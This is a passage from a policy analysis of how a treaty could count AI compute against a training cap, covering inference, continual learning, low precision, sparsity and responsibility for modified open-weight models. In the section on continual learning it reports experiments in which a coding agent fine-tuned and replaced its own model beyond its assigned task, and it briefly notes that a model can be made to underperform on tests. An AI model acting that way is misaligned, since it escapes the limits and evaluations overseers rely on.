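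The objection to leaving out inference is that the cap would limit a model's training but not what people can do with it. Ansari argues that an ability that would take 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers immediately might take only 10^24 in one that samples repeatedly or reasons at length. By Ord's rule, the second model would need about 720 times as much inference as the first.

Negotiators could allow for this by choosing a lower cap. If they expected people to use up to 27 times the normal inference, they could set the cap at a tenth of the training compute they wanted to prevent. But they would have to lower it again whenever a new technique made more inference useful.

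### Combining training and inference in one index

Ellis-Mohr and colleagues suggest measuring both kinds of compute together:

**index = a × log(training compute) + b × log(inference compute)**

They call the formula imperfect and don't give values for a and b. Under Ord's rule, a would be 1 and b would be 0.7. If a treaty then set the limit so that a model trained with 10^25 FLOP could use 4 × 10^15 FLOP per answer, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP could use 27 times as much.

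The result depends heavily on b. Suppose someone runs a model trained with 10^24 FLOP using 10,000 times the normal inference. The model counts as one trained with 10^26 FLOP if b is 0.5, the low end of Ord's range, and 10^28 FLOP if b is 1, the high end. The value of b also varies by task, since extra inference helps a great deal in mathematics and perhaps not at all in translation.

Pistillo and Villalobos propose a similar rule for trigger thresholds. Their rule would convert inference compute above the normal amount into training compute and add it to the total. In their example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP normally uses 10^11 FLOP per request. If the developer used 10^15 FLOP per request instead, the model's total would count as 10^26 FLOP. They describe the increase in compute per request as three orders of magnitude, although it is four.

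The choice of 10^11 FLOP as the normal amount is a bigger problem. A model of that size uses roughly that much to write one token, so an ordinary answer of several thousand tokens would take close to 10^15 FLOP. Almost every answer would count as excessive unless the rule specified whether the normal amount applies to a token, an answer or a whole task.

Ord's main objection is that compute thresholds are meant to identify dangerous models, not dangerous ways of using them. Under an index that counted inference, the same weights could be lawful in a chat service and unlawful in a laboratory that runs them overnight on one problem. A developer applying for permission to train a model could not know how much inference users would later run, especially if it planned to publish the weights.

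Ord suggests a possible alternative with two thresholds, one for all models above 10^26 FLOP and another for models above, say, 10^24 FLOP if their post-training taught them to benefit from heavy inference. Scaled to the example cap, the limits would be 10^25 and 10^23 FLOP. An inspector could apply this rule because it depends on how the developer trained the model. But developers now commonly train models to reason at length, so the lower limit would effectively be the cap for most models.

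### A separate limit on inference

A treaty could also limit inference separately. Koopmanschap and Barten list the thresholds in earlier proposals. Two of those proposals combine a training cap of 10^27 FLOP with a limit on processing speed. Miotti's would prohibit speeds above 10^19 FLOP/s, and Aguirre's would prohibit speeds above 10^20 FLOP/s. These are the combined peak speeds of about 10,000 and 100,000 H100s. In both proposals, licensing or monitoring begins at a hundredth of the prohibited speed.

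An inspector could work out the peak speed from the number and type of chips, without knowing what the chips were doing. But a speed limit would not stop a developer from concentrating its chips on one problem. At 10% utilization, chips with a combined peak speed of 10^19 FLOP/s could use 8.6 × 10^22 FLOP on a single problem in one day, over 20 million times as much as the example model uses for an ordinary answer.

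A limit on a company's total inference capacity would have the same weakness and would also restrict harmless services. A million people asking short questions could use as much of the limit as one team running the model at full power. Ord also points out that inference is easier to spread across many sites than training is, so officials who watched only the largest data centers could miss much of it.

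A limit per task would target concentrated use more directly. But if the treaty allowed 10^17 FLOP per task, the example model could process only 250,000 tokens, and an AI agent working on a large program could easily need more. People could also get around the limit by splitting a project into smaller tasks, or by sending the same question from 100 accounts and keeping the best answer.

Rules on inference would be hardest to enforce against technically advanced states that run models themselves, which is where a treaty most needs enforcement. Ansari rated 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or enforcing such rules and found that 15 use technology that commercial providers already run, but none was adequate against such a state.

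The most workable arrangement is probably to leave inference out of the cap, set the cap low enough to account for it, and require developers and cloud companies to report unusually large jobs. A mistake about an ordinary job would then cause only extra paperwork.

### Why "prior to deployment" fails for models that keep learning

The case for leaving inference out depends on the weights staying the same after release. In continual learning, the developer keeps training a model while people use it, perhaps releasing a new version every week. This is still training, but rules written for finished models may not count it.

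Recital 111 of the AI Act covers methods meant to improve a model "prior to deployment". If deployment means the first release, no later training counts, so a developer could release a model after 10^24 FLOP of training and do the other 90% of its planned training afterwards. But if every update is a new deployment, all training comes before some deployment, and the phrase excludes no training. The European Commission's guidelines avoid the problem by counting a developer's training over the model's whole life, but they aren't binding.

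Continual learning also makes it unclear when a developer should notify officials. Erben and colleagues note that the developer never commits to the full amount of training at a single moment. They suggest that it should notify officials when it adopts a training plan that it expects will take the model over the threshold within a set period.

Some training after release may be unplanned. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* describes controlled experiments in which a coding agent, given a routine software maintenance task, fine-tuned the open-weight model it ran on and replaced it with the new version, although nobody had told it to train anything. A counting rule should therefore include any training that changes the weights, whoever or whatever starts it.

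### Four ways to count training after release

Suppose the developer releases the example model with a total of 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, counting only operations that change its weights. It then adds 2 × 10^23 FLOP of training a week, which is enough for about 167 billion tokens and would take about 830 H100s running at 40% utilization. The model's total reaches the cap of 10^25 after eight weeks and 1.88 × 10^25 after a year.

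| Counting rule | Amount compared with the cap after a year | When the developer exceeds the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Running total over the model's life | 1.88 × 10^25 | Week 9 |
| Rolling total over 52 weeks | 1.04 × 10^25 | Week 9 |
| Fresh count at each weekly release | 2 × 10^23 | Never |
| Updates added to the total only when tests show a change in behavior | Depends on the tests | Around week 13, if the tests can detect a 2% drop in loss |

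A running total applies the lineage total to a model already in use. Of the four rules, only this one reliably limits how much training goes into the weights. The developer would have to stop updating the model after eight weeks, even if the updates only taught it about recent events. An extra allowance of 10^24 FLOP for models at the cap would last another five weeks.

The developer could train more slowly instead. Spread over a year, the 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP left at release would allow about 3.1 × 10^22 FLOP a week, which would cover training on 26 billion tokens. That might be enough to keep up with the news.

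Under a rolling total, the developer would also have to pause after eight weeks, because the original training would still fall within the past 52 weeks. Once that training was more than a year old, the developer could resume at up to 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP a week, almost the planned rate. Any rolling limit lets a model's total keep growing, in this case by nearly 10^25 FLOP a year.

Restarting the count at each release is the weakest rule. Each weekly update uses only 2% of the cap, so after five years the developer could have a model trained with a total of 6 × 10^25 FLOP. If the count for an update came close to the cap, the developer could release new versions more often.

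Counting updates only when they change the model's behavior is attractive because governments care about what a model can do. The Joint Research Centre published a study on this approach in the same collection as the one by Erben and colleagues. But many changes that are each too small to notice can add up. By the scaling law that Pistillo and Villalobos use for fine-tuning, the first weekly update would lower the example model's loss by about 0.35%, well within the roughly 1% by which measured loss varies anyway. After a year, the loss would be about 11% lower. The tests would therefore have to compare each version with the original release or the last version counted, not with the previous week's.

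Erben and colleagues list further problems with measuring capabilities directly. Test scores depend on how the tester words the questions, and a developer can make its model do badly on purpose. Testing also happens only after training, which is too late for a cap.

The best choice for a cap seems to be a running total, with behavior tests to check what developers report. Officials could adapt the notification rule that Erben and colleagues suggest by approving a series of updates in advance. The developer in the example might get permission for eight weeks of updates at 2 × 10^23 FLOP a week, after which it would need to stop updating the model or start a new one.

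### When user conversations become training data

Some of the new text used for updates may come from conversations with users. Training on those conversations counts like any other training. It is less clear whether the inference that produced the model's replies should count, since the developer ran it to serve customers.

Suppose the example model generates 5 trillion tokens for customers in a month, which takes 2 × 10^24 FLOP, and the developer then trains on 50 billion of them.

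| What counts | FLOP added that month |
|---|---|
| Training on the selected tokens | 6 × 10^22 |
| Training, plus writing the selected tokens | 8 × 10^22 |
| Training, plus writing all the customers' tokens | 2.06 × 10^24 |

Counting all the customers' tokens would use up a fifth of the cap every month, mostly for answers that had nothing to do with training. But if none of them counted, a developer could get around the cap by offering a free programming assistant, having it write several drafts for each request, and training on the drafts that users accepted. The drafts would work much like rollouts, with the users acting as the verifier.

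Dean and Larsen propose logs for limiting chip time. These logs would mark customer work that feeds back into training, even if the developer paraphrases it first. That would make it possible to count the inference behind the selected conversations, as in the second row of the table.

That would still reward a developer for picking the best 1% of its conversations. But counting the other 99% seems too harsh if customers really wanted those answers. A reasonable compromise would be to count all the inference behind text that no outside customer requested, such as extra drafts, and text that the developer's own staff or affiliates requested for use in training. The inference behind other conversations would count only if they were used in training.

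### Memory and notes

A model can also improve without any change to its weights. Many AI systems keep notes about a user or a project and give them to the model later. The notes could also contain general lessons, such as methods that worked on earlier problems. Erben and colleagues leave out improvements that don't change a model's weights, so their framework would not count the computation used to write such notes. Ansari argues that an AI agent's ability can come as much from its memory and tools as from the model itself.

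Leaving most notes out of the count seems harmless. When a model records a customer's preferences, only that customer benefits, and the computation is small. But suppose the developer has the example model spend 2 × 10^24 FLOP working through programming problems, then gives every copy the million tokens of notes it wrote about them. The developer does this computation once, and later answers improve for everyone. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes the effect of training in the same way.

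Unlike weights, notes are limited in practice by the compute needed to read them. For the example model, reading a million tokens takes 4 × 10^17 FLOP, a hundred times as much as writing an ordinary answer. The developer could reduce this compute by storing the results for reuse, or by having the system look up only the relevant notes.

A treaty could count the computation used to write notes when the developer produces them for general use and the work takes more than, say, 10^23 FLOP. Notes that the system writes for a single customer would not count. If the developer later trained the model on any of these notes, they would fall under the rules for synthetic data. Inspectors who test for changes in behavior should also test the model with its notes available, because testing the weights alone would miss what the notes had added.

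## How to count operations at low precision, with sparsity and at partial utilization

The totals so far count every operation equally. But chips can compute at higher or lower precision, skip some operations, repeat others and sit idle part of the time. Depending on how a treaty handles these cases, pre-training the example model could count as anything from 1.8 × 10^24 to 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, with the same number of parameters and the same training text.

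### Why shorter numbers make chips faster

A computer stores a floating-point number as a sign, some digits (the mantissa) and an exponent that sets the size. A 32-bit number holds about seven decimal digits. Developers have mostly moved to 16 bits for training, and many now use 8. The 4-bit formats on Nvidia's Blackwell chips have one bit for the sign, two for the exponent and one for the mantissa, which leaves eight possible sizes: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. Each small block of numbers shares a scale factor so that the format can cover a realistic range.

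Shorter numbers take up less memory, so more of them reach the processor at once. The circuits that multiply them are also smaller, so more of them fit on a chip. Erben and colleagues give the rule of thumb that halving the bits doubles the speed. Nvidia's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) lists the GB200 chip as twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, and four times as fast at 4 bits. The GB300 is six times as fast at 4 bits as at 16. These are peak speeds, and the gain in practice is usually smaller.

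### How much a 4-bit operation is worth

The evidence suggests that a 4-bit operation contributes nearly as much to a model's training as a 16-bit one, so a treaty that counted it as a quarter of an operation would probably understate the training done. Researchers test this by training the same model on the same text in both formats, with the same number of operations, and comparing the losses.

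In *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining*, Kim, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested 4-bit training methods on a model with 430 million parameters. The best method raised the loss by 1.07%. From a larger set of runs, they estimated that using 8 bits in the forward pass is like losing 1–2% of a model's parameters, and that using 4 bits is like losing about 8%. Both formats also added a small error that more text or parameters would not remove, which was much larger at 4 bits.

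All their models had fewer than a billion parameters, but the gap is similar or smaller in larger ones. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026) reports gaps of just under 1.2% for a model with 8 billion parameters and 0.81% for one with 30 billion, 3 billion of them active, each trained on a trillion tokens. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) reports a gap below 0.6% at 8 billion active parameters. The largest published test is Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), a model with 55 billion active parameters trained mainly in 4 bits on 20 trillion tokens. Its average gap was below 0.4%. For comparison, however, Nvidia switched copies of the model to 16 bits at three points and trained them a little further, rather than training a second full model. That further training may not recover everything the earlier 4-bit training had lost.

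By the scaling law that Pistillo and Villalobos use for fine-tuning, closing a 1% gap in loss takes about 7% more compute. Nvidia's experiments with an 8-billion-parameter model suggest a higher figure. Loss ended about 2.5% higher than in 16-bit training with one 4-bit format and about 1.5% higher with another, and the worse format needed 36% more text to match the better one. On these figures, if 4-bit training ends with a 1% loss gap, each 4-bit operation is worth between 74% and 94% of a 16-bit operation.

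Some evidence is less favorable to low precision. *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) found that more training text eventually makes a model trained at low precision worse. Agrusa and colleagues kept the last 15% of their 8-billion-parameter network in 16 bits because it became unstable after 300 billion tokens when every layer used 4 bits. They also found that weaker methods often looked better early in training, which is a reason to distrust short experiments.

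Researchers also disagree about which format makes the best use of chip time. *Quartet* (2025) suggests that 4-bit training might have been the best choice for models like Llama 3. Kim and colleagues predict that the best precision rises with the compute budget. In one of their scenarios, 8 bits is the better choice above about 5 × 10^22 FLOP, which is far below the example cap.

### Four ways to count the same training

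The European Commission's guidelines count all operations equally, whatever their precision. SB 53 does not mention precision, but counts integer operations as well as floating-point ones. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues uses the higher of the raw total and the equivalent number of 16-bit operations. It doesn't explain how to calculate the equivalent, so the table below assumes it depends on the number of bits.

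American export controls on chips use a different measure, total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each input. A treaty that applied the same idea to training would multiply the number of operations by their bit length. The table divides the result by 16 to make it comparable with the counts under the other rules.

| Counting rule | 32 bits | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
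|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines | 7.2 × 10^24 | 7.2 × 10^24 | 7.2 × 10^24 | 7.2 × 10^24 |
| SB 53 | 7.2 × 10^24 | 7.2 × 10^24 | 7.2 × 10^24 | 7.2 × 10^24 |
| Draft treaty | 1.44 × 10^25 | 7.2 × 10^24 | 7.2 × 10^24 | 7.2 × 10^24 |
| Operations × bits ÷ 16 | 1.44 × 10^25 | 7.2 × 10^24 | 3.6 × 10^24 | 1.8 × 10^24 |
| Days on 10,000 chips, if speed doubles with each halving | 42 | 21 | 10 | 5 |

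Multiplying operations by bit length works well for rating chips because the result is similar whichever number format is used. A GB200 performs four times as many operations at 4 bits as at 16, so the product is the same. For training, the method mostly measures chip time, and it would leave a large loophole in a cap. A developer using 4 bits could perform 4 × 10^25 operations under a limit of 10^25 operations at 16 bits. Even if each 4-bit operation were worth only 74% of a 16-bit one, the model would have had the equivalent of about 3 × 10^25 FLOP of ordinary training.

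Weighting by bits would also be hard to check, because training runs mix formats. If the example developer ran 15% of the operations in 16 bits and the rest in 4, the weighted total would be 2.6 × 10^24 instead of 1.8 × 10^24. An inspector would need to know the format of every layer to calculate that total. A single multiplication can also combine two formats. DeepSeek (2026) describes multiplying 4-bit weights by 8-bit inputs in its V4 models, and anyone writing a rule based on bit length would have to specify which number to use.

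Counting every operation equally is simpler than weighting them by precision, and it better matches the evidence on capability. It slightly overcounts training in 4 bits, but developers can choose a longer format. The draft treaty also counts operations equally at 16 bits and below. It counts 32-bit operations twice, which seems unnecessary because Erben and colleagues report that 32-bit training is only marginally better for the same number of operations. However, few developers would have a reason to train in 32 bits.

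The treaty should refer to integer operations as well as floating-point ones, as California does. The AI Act's threshold refers only to floating-point operations, so a developer that trained with 8-bit integers could argue that most of its operations didn't count. The Frontier Model Forum also recommends counting both kinds.

### Chip-equivalent units

Even if operations count equally at every precision, regulators still need to track how fast chips become. The draft treaty measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or a total processing performance of 15,824 (989 × 16). The treaty requires any group of chips above 16 H100-equivalents to be in a monitored facility. This threshold is meant to be low enough that an unmonitored group would take impractically long to exceed the cap.

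At 16 bits and 40% utilization, a group of exactly that size would take about five years to reach the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP. If the chips ran 4-bit operations six times as fast, as the GB300 does, and utilization stayed the same, they would need only ten months. The draft doesn't specify which format to use when rating a chip. Rating a GB300 by its 4-bit performance would give it 1.5 times as many H100-equivalents as rating it by its 16-bit performance, which would offset only part of the sixfold speedup. For a limit on unmonitored chips, a safer rule would be to rate each chip by the most operations per second it can perform in any format suitable for training.

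### Models that use only some of their parameters

For mixture-of-experts models, negotiators can count only the active parameters or all of them, and the difference can be very large. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for any one token, and DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens:

- **Active parameters:** 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion = 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP
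- **All parameters:** 6 × 1.6 trillion × 33 trillion = 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP

The pre-training is 3% below the example cap by the first figure and 32 times the cap by the second. The formula omits the computation for attention, which could be enough to push the first figure over the cap.

Erben and colleagues recommend counting only active parameters. That seems right for a cap on computation, since the advantage of a sparse design is an efficiency gain like any other. The chips never perform the other 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP that counting all parameters would add, so an inspector using the hardware method would find no trace of them. The argument for counting all parameters is that the idle ones still make the model better. They hold knowledge that other tokens will need, and Nvidia credits the design with higher accuracy per active parameter. A cap that counts only active parameters therefore encourages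 developers to build larger and sparser models. The treaty would have to state the rule explicitly, because the formula in the Commission's guidelines uses the total number of parameters, though the Commission offers it only for some dense models, which use every parameter for every token.

### Multiplying by zero

Structured sparsity works on a smaller scale. In Nvidia's 2:4 pattern, two of every four neighboring weights are zero, and the chip can skip them. Erben and colleagues would count only operations on non-zero weights. Casper and colleagues would count every operation the hardware carries out, including multiplications by zero, because developers often improve models with techniques that produce zeros.

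The two rules give different totals only when the chip multiplies by zeros instead of skipping them. If half the example model's weights were zero during pre-training and the chips multiplied by them anyway, the total would be 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP under the first rule and 7.2 × 10^24 under the second. The second rule, which counts what the chip does, is easier to verify and prevents a developer from claiming a lower count for weights that were zero only part of the time.

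A more common problem is that manufacturers advertise the speed their chips reach with this sparsity pattern. Nvidia's headline figure for the H100 is about twice the 989 trillion operations per second that the chip can perform on ordinary data. An inspector who used the headline figure for the example model, with 40% utilization, would get 1.44 × 10^25 FLOP and conclude that the developer had broken the treaty.

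The error can also produce an undercount. If the developer calculated its utilization against the headline speed, it would report 20%, and an inspector who combined that with the ordinary speed would get 3.6 × 10^24. The peak speed and the utilization therefore have to refer to the same format and the same kind of operation. The draft treaty avoids part of this problem by defining chip capacity in terms of "non-sparse" performance.

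When jobs in different formats share a chip, even good records may not show how much of the chip's time each job used. Erben and colleagues suggest using the peak speed of the shortest format as a cautious assumption. If a chip spends half its working time on 16-bit training and half on 8-bit inference at the same utilization, this assumption would overstate the number of operations by a third.

### Charging for idle chips

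A treaty could ignore utilization and count compute at the chips' peak speed. An inspector would then need to know only the type of chip, the number of chips and the dates of the training run. But time when the chips were idle would also count toward the developer's cap. For the example model's pre-training, 10,000 H100s running for 21 days would count as 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, although they performed only 40% of that.

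This would also treat equally capable models differently. The same pre-training run would count as 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP at 60% utilization, the top of the typical range, and as 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP at 20%, the bottom. Some idle time is hard to avoid. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, hardware fails about once every 30 minutes.

Raising the cap to allow for average utilization would not solve the problem. If negotiators assumed 40% utilization and set the limit at 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP of peak capacity, a developer with 60% utilization could perform 1.5 × 10^25 real operations. It would work better to count operations at peak speed unless the developer supplies records showing lower utilization. For very large clusters, Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators accept averages for the whole run instead of a log for each chip.

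### Repeated calculations

Developers often save memory by recalculating intermediate results during the backward pass. Repeating the whole forward pass adds 2N operations per token to the usual 6N. For the example model, that would raise pre-training from 7.2 × 10^24 to 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP and leave almost no room under the cap for reinforcement learning.

The Frontier Model Forum and the European Commission leave these operations out. Casper and colleagues would include them, because they worry that each exclusion gives developers another way to hide part of a project.

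The case for exclusion is stronger for recomputation than for most other techniques. Two developers could train identical models, but only the one whose chips had less memory would need to repeat calculations. Counting them would penalize that developer without limiting what its model could do. Exclusion also leaves limited room for abuse, because a full repeat of the forward pass adds a third to the total and inspectors could reject any larger deduction.

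The choice of utilization figure can determine whether repeated operations count, without anyone noticing. The usual measure, model FLOP utilization, divides the number of tokens the chips process per second by the most they could process given the model's design. Repeated operations don't increase the number of tokens, so this measure counts them as idle time. A measure of how busy the chips' circuits are would include them. If the example developer repeated every forward pass, the same run could have a utilization of 40% by the first measure and 53% by the second.

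### Networks with binary weights

Some experimental models have weights that can only be +1 or −1. Multiplying a number by such a weight either leaves it unchanged or reverses its sign, so the chip can add and subtract instead of multiplying. Under a rule that counted only multiplications, the forward pass would add almost nothing to the total. *QuEST* (2025) reports stable training with both weights and intermediate results at 1 bit, although its best trade-off was at about 4 bits.

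Erben and colleagues would count the operations the chip actually performs. For BitNet, a design with binary weights, they suggest the formula could fall from 6 × N × D to as little as 0.16 × N × D. The example model's pre-training would then count as 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, about 2% of the cap, and the developer could train on 50 times as much text before reaching the limit.

Erben and colleagues based that formula on energy use, not on a count of operations. They divided the energy that an ordinary model uses for a multiplication and an addition (7.66 picojoules) by the energy BitNet uses (0.20), then divided the 6 by the result, 38. BitNet still performs the additions, but they use less energy. The figures are for inference. The saving would be smaller in training, because developers usually keep a more precise copy of the weights and update it with ordinary multiplications.

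Counting real operations would still give binary networks a lower total. If the chip only adds in the forward pass and in the part of the backward pass that uses the binary weights, it performs about four operations per weight and token instead of six, or 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP for the example model. A cap could remove this difference by counting two operations whenever a weight is applied to a number, however the chip does this. The example model would then count as 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP in any format. This rule might be too strict for binary networks, which probably learn less from each operation, but it would prevent developers from gaining a large new allowance under the cap by changing the arithmetic.

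## Which state answers for compute added to foreign or open-weight models

Governments could agree on how to count a model's training compute and still disagree about which of them had broken the treaty. Suppose the cap is 10^25 FLOP, and a firm in state A trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and publishes the weights. A firm in state B downloads them, trains the model with another 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP and publishes the result. A firm in state C then adds 10^24 FLOP to B's version. The total is now 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP, 5% over the cap, although no state hosted a run above the cap and the run that took the total over it was only a tenth of the cap's size.

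If C's firm had started from A's weights instead of B's, there would be two separate lawful models, at 9.5 × 10^24 and 9 × 10^24 FLOP. Anyone who merged them, perhaps in a fourth state, would create a model with a total of 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP while doing almost no computation.

### Four ways to assign the excess

| Rule | State A | State B | State C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge the last modifier with the whole lineage | 8 × 10^24, lawful | 9.5 × 10^24, lawful | 1.05 × 10^25, unlawful |
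| Charge each state only for what it added | 8 × 10^24, lawful | 1.5 × 10^24, lawful | 10^24, lawful |
| Hold a releasing state responsible for foreseeable additions | 1.05 × 10^25, unlawful if both additions were foreseeable | 1.05 × 10^25, unlawful if C's addition was foreseeable | 10^24, lawful |
| Limit every modification to 10^24 FLOP | Not a modification | 1.5 × 10^24, unlawful | 10^24, just lawful |

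Counting the whole lineage's compute against the last modifier puts the duty on the government that can still prevent the breach. C's inspectors could refuse the run before it started, because the model had only 5 × 10^23 FLOP left under the cap. But they would have to rely on figures from A and B. If A's firm estimated its total to within 30%, as the EU allows, the true figure could be from 5.6 × 10^24 to 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP. C might get the blame for an error made in A, or A's model might have been over the cap from the start.

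If each state answers only for the compute its own firms add, no government needs foreign records, but the model can exceed the cap without any state breaking the treaty. Ten more firms in ten more states could each add 9 × 10^24 FLOP and bring the model's total to ten times the cap.

The argument for holding the releasing state responsible is that publication is the last moment when one government can control the weights. But it is hard to decide which additions are foreseeable. The European Commission considers that a model's original provider cannot reasonably foresee how the risks will change if someone modifies the model with more than a third of its original training compute. If a treaty treated all smaller additions as foreseeable, A would answer for both B and C, which together added 31%. To leave room for such additions, A's firm would have to stop training at 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP before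 publishing, while a competitor that kept its weights secret could use the full 10^25 FLOP. A would also answer for firms that its inspectors cannot visit.

A separate limit on modifications is the easiest to apply. B's inspectors would need to know only that the run started from existing weights and would exceed 10^24 FLOP. However, three lawful modifications in three states would still take A's model to 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Preventing that requires a cumulative limit, which needs the same records as the lineage rule.

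### How existing rules treat the example

The European Commission uses the same one-third figure to decide when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the new version. A Commission spokesperson quoted in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general-purpose AI model or not* said many European businesses don't develop their own models.

A third of 8 × 10^24 is about 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP, so neither B's firm nor C's would become a provider. A's firm did not have to notify the Commission because it trained its model with less than 10^25 FLOP. The final model would therefore exceed the EU's threshold, apparently without any company having to report it. The guidelines count the compute behind inherited weights, but this leads to a report only if some company is responsible for the total. The Commission could still classify the model as risky on its own initiative.

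If a company can't find out or estimate the original total, the guidelines substitute a fixed figure of a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original model is already classed as posing systemic risk, or a third of 10^23 FLOP if it isn't. A's model would be in the lower group, so B's firm would become a provider at 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, and its run was 45 times that size. Missing records therefore count against the modifier, which is a useful principle for a cap. But the higher figure depends on the main threshold, and *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that the Commission had not committed to updating that threshold.

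The Commission chose a share of the original compute because training a larger model on the same amount of new text takes more compute. It acknowledges that few modifications may exceed a third now, but expects more to in the future. A developer that did as much reinforcement learning as Cursor reportedly did for Composer 1.5 would exceed a third of the pre-training compute of any model it had downloaded.

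California's vetoed SB 1047 used a fixed amount instead. The final text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) treated a company as a developer, responsible for the modified model, if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations, costing more than $10 million, to fine-tune a model the bill already covered. Below that amount of compute, the modified copy could still be a "derivative" of the original. The original developer would have had to take reasonable care that derivatives didn't pose an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, and to describe in its safety plan how it tested for the risks of later modifications. Read literally, though, the definition of a derivative omitted models whose fine-tuning cost less than $10 million, perhaps by mistake.

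Scaled to the example, the bill's secondary threshold would be 3 × 10^24 FLOP and would apply only to models that had already passed 10^25 FLOP. A's model had not, so B and C could modify it without triggering the secondary threshold. This kind of rule controls changes to models that are already very large, but it doesn't stop a series of firms from building such a model in stages.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues comes closest to a general limit on modifications. Its post-training limit, scaled to the example, is 10^24 FLOP, which B's run exceeds and C's just meets. The limit would apply to neither run if it covers only models older than the treaty and A's model is newer. Because the limit is a fixed amount, it is strictest for the largest models. The draft's actual limit of 10^23 FLOP would allow about 41 billion tokens of further training on Llama 3.1 405B, but about 2 trillion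 on a model with 8 billion parameters.

Casper and colleagues propose an exemption for open resources, under which each firm in the example would count only its own addition. They suggest an exception for a developer's own releases from roughly the previous six months, which makes the total depend on who does the training. If A's firm added 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP to its own model three months after publishing it, its total would be 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP, while an unconnected firm abroad that did the same training would have a total of 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

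Casper and colleagues would treat the firms as one developer if they had a formal agreement. SB 1047 defined a person more broadly, to include any group of persons "acting in concert". A treaty could use similar wording to cover firms that coordinate across borders without a contract, but investigators would have to gather evidence in several countries. Casper and colleagues also suggest that regulators may want special rules for open models that have already passed a threshold, because a modest amount of further training can change them substantially.

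### When a government is responsible for a company

A treaty binds governments, but companies do most of the training. The general rules on when a state has broken its obligations are in *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), a set of articles by the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts. Under these articles, a state commits a wrongful act if conduct attributable to it, including a failure to act, breaches one of its international obligations.

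The articles don't define a state's obligations, so the treaty should specify which of the four rules applies. The commentary's principle that "each State is responsible for its own conduct" doesn't settle whether to charge C for only 10^24 FLOP. If the treaty prohibits any run that takes a model's total over the cap, allowing such a run is C's own conduct.

A private company's training run is not normally an act of a state, even the one where the company is registered. It becomes one if the company acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. A run by a government agency or a regional government is always an act of the state, so if C's defense ministry did the training, C could not argue that it had merely failed to notice the run.

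A government can also be responsible for failing to stop a company. The usual example is the seizure of an embassy by private individuals. The host state isn't responsible for the seizure, but it is responsible if it didn't take all necessary steps to protect the embassy. A United Nations record of the International Law Commission's debates makes the same point about officials who should have prevented or punished a private act.

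In international law, due diligence is the duty to make a reasonable effort. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible after mines in its waters damaged two British warships. The court concluded that Albania must have known about the mines and had failed to warn the ships, though it did not find that Albania had laid them.

C's responsibility likewise depends on what its inspectors knew or should have known about the model's history. If B's firm had published its total, C should have checked it and refused the run. If B's firm had hidden its training and passed the weights off as A's, C's inspectors would have calculated a total of 9 × 10^24 FLOP and could reasonably have approved the run.

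The draft treaty doesn't make clear whether a reasonable effort is enough. Article IV requires each party "not to permit" runs above the limits, which a government might satisfy by passing a law and enforcing it properly. Article I requires parties to prohibit and prevent the development of superintelligence, and "prevent" could mean that any violation puts the state in breach, however careful its officials were. A strict duty would encourage better inspections, but it would also put a government in breach even if a company had deceived it.

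Some defenses would fail under either duty. C could not rely on a national law that exempted open-weight models, because a state's own law doesn't excuse a breach of international law. C also could not defend itself by showing that the model had harmed nobody, unless the treaty made harm part of the violation.

The general law is less helpful on how A, B and C share responsibility. The chapter *State Responsibility* notes the criticism that the International Law Commission's articles barely cover states that together cause a single, indivisible injury. But the articles mostly apply where states haven't agreed on more specific rules, so a treaty can divide the duties.

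One sensible approach would make each government responsible for what it can control. A would have to ensure that its firm published an accurate compute total with the weights, and B would have to ensure that its firm added the new training to that total. C would have to refuse any run that took the model over the cap. If A's figure was wrong, A would be responsible, and C would be responsible only if it had reason to doubt the figure. The EU's rules for high-risk AI systems are a partial parallel. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a Brussels think tank, explains that a company whose modification makes a system high-risk may become its new provider, while companies earlier in the chain may still have to help.

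### Weights from outside the treaty

Suppose state D never joins the treaty and one of its firms publishes the weights of a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP. D has broken no treaty obligation. Firms in member states can download and run the model, since a cap on training doesn't limit use. The treaty can only control the training compute those firms add to the model.

If C's firm counts only its own training, it can add 10^25 FLOP and end up with a model at 6 × 10^25. If it must also count the earlier training, it can't lawfully train the model at all. The draft treaty's lower limit for post-training would be a reasonable compromise, but it might not cover D's model if D's firm trained it after the treaty took effect. Drafters should extend the lower limit to all weights from outside the treaty, whatever their date, and make it cumulative.

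A member state might also try to move its own projects to D. The training could count as C's own act under the general law if C's government directed the firm in D, but probably not if private investors from C merely paid for it. The draft treaty addresses this by allowing only parties to own or operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. It also requires every party to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures against development in other states.

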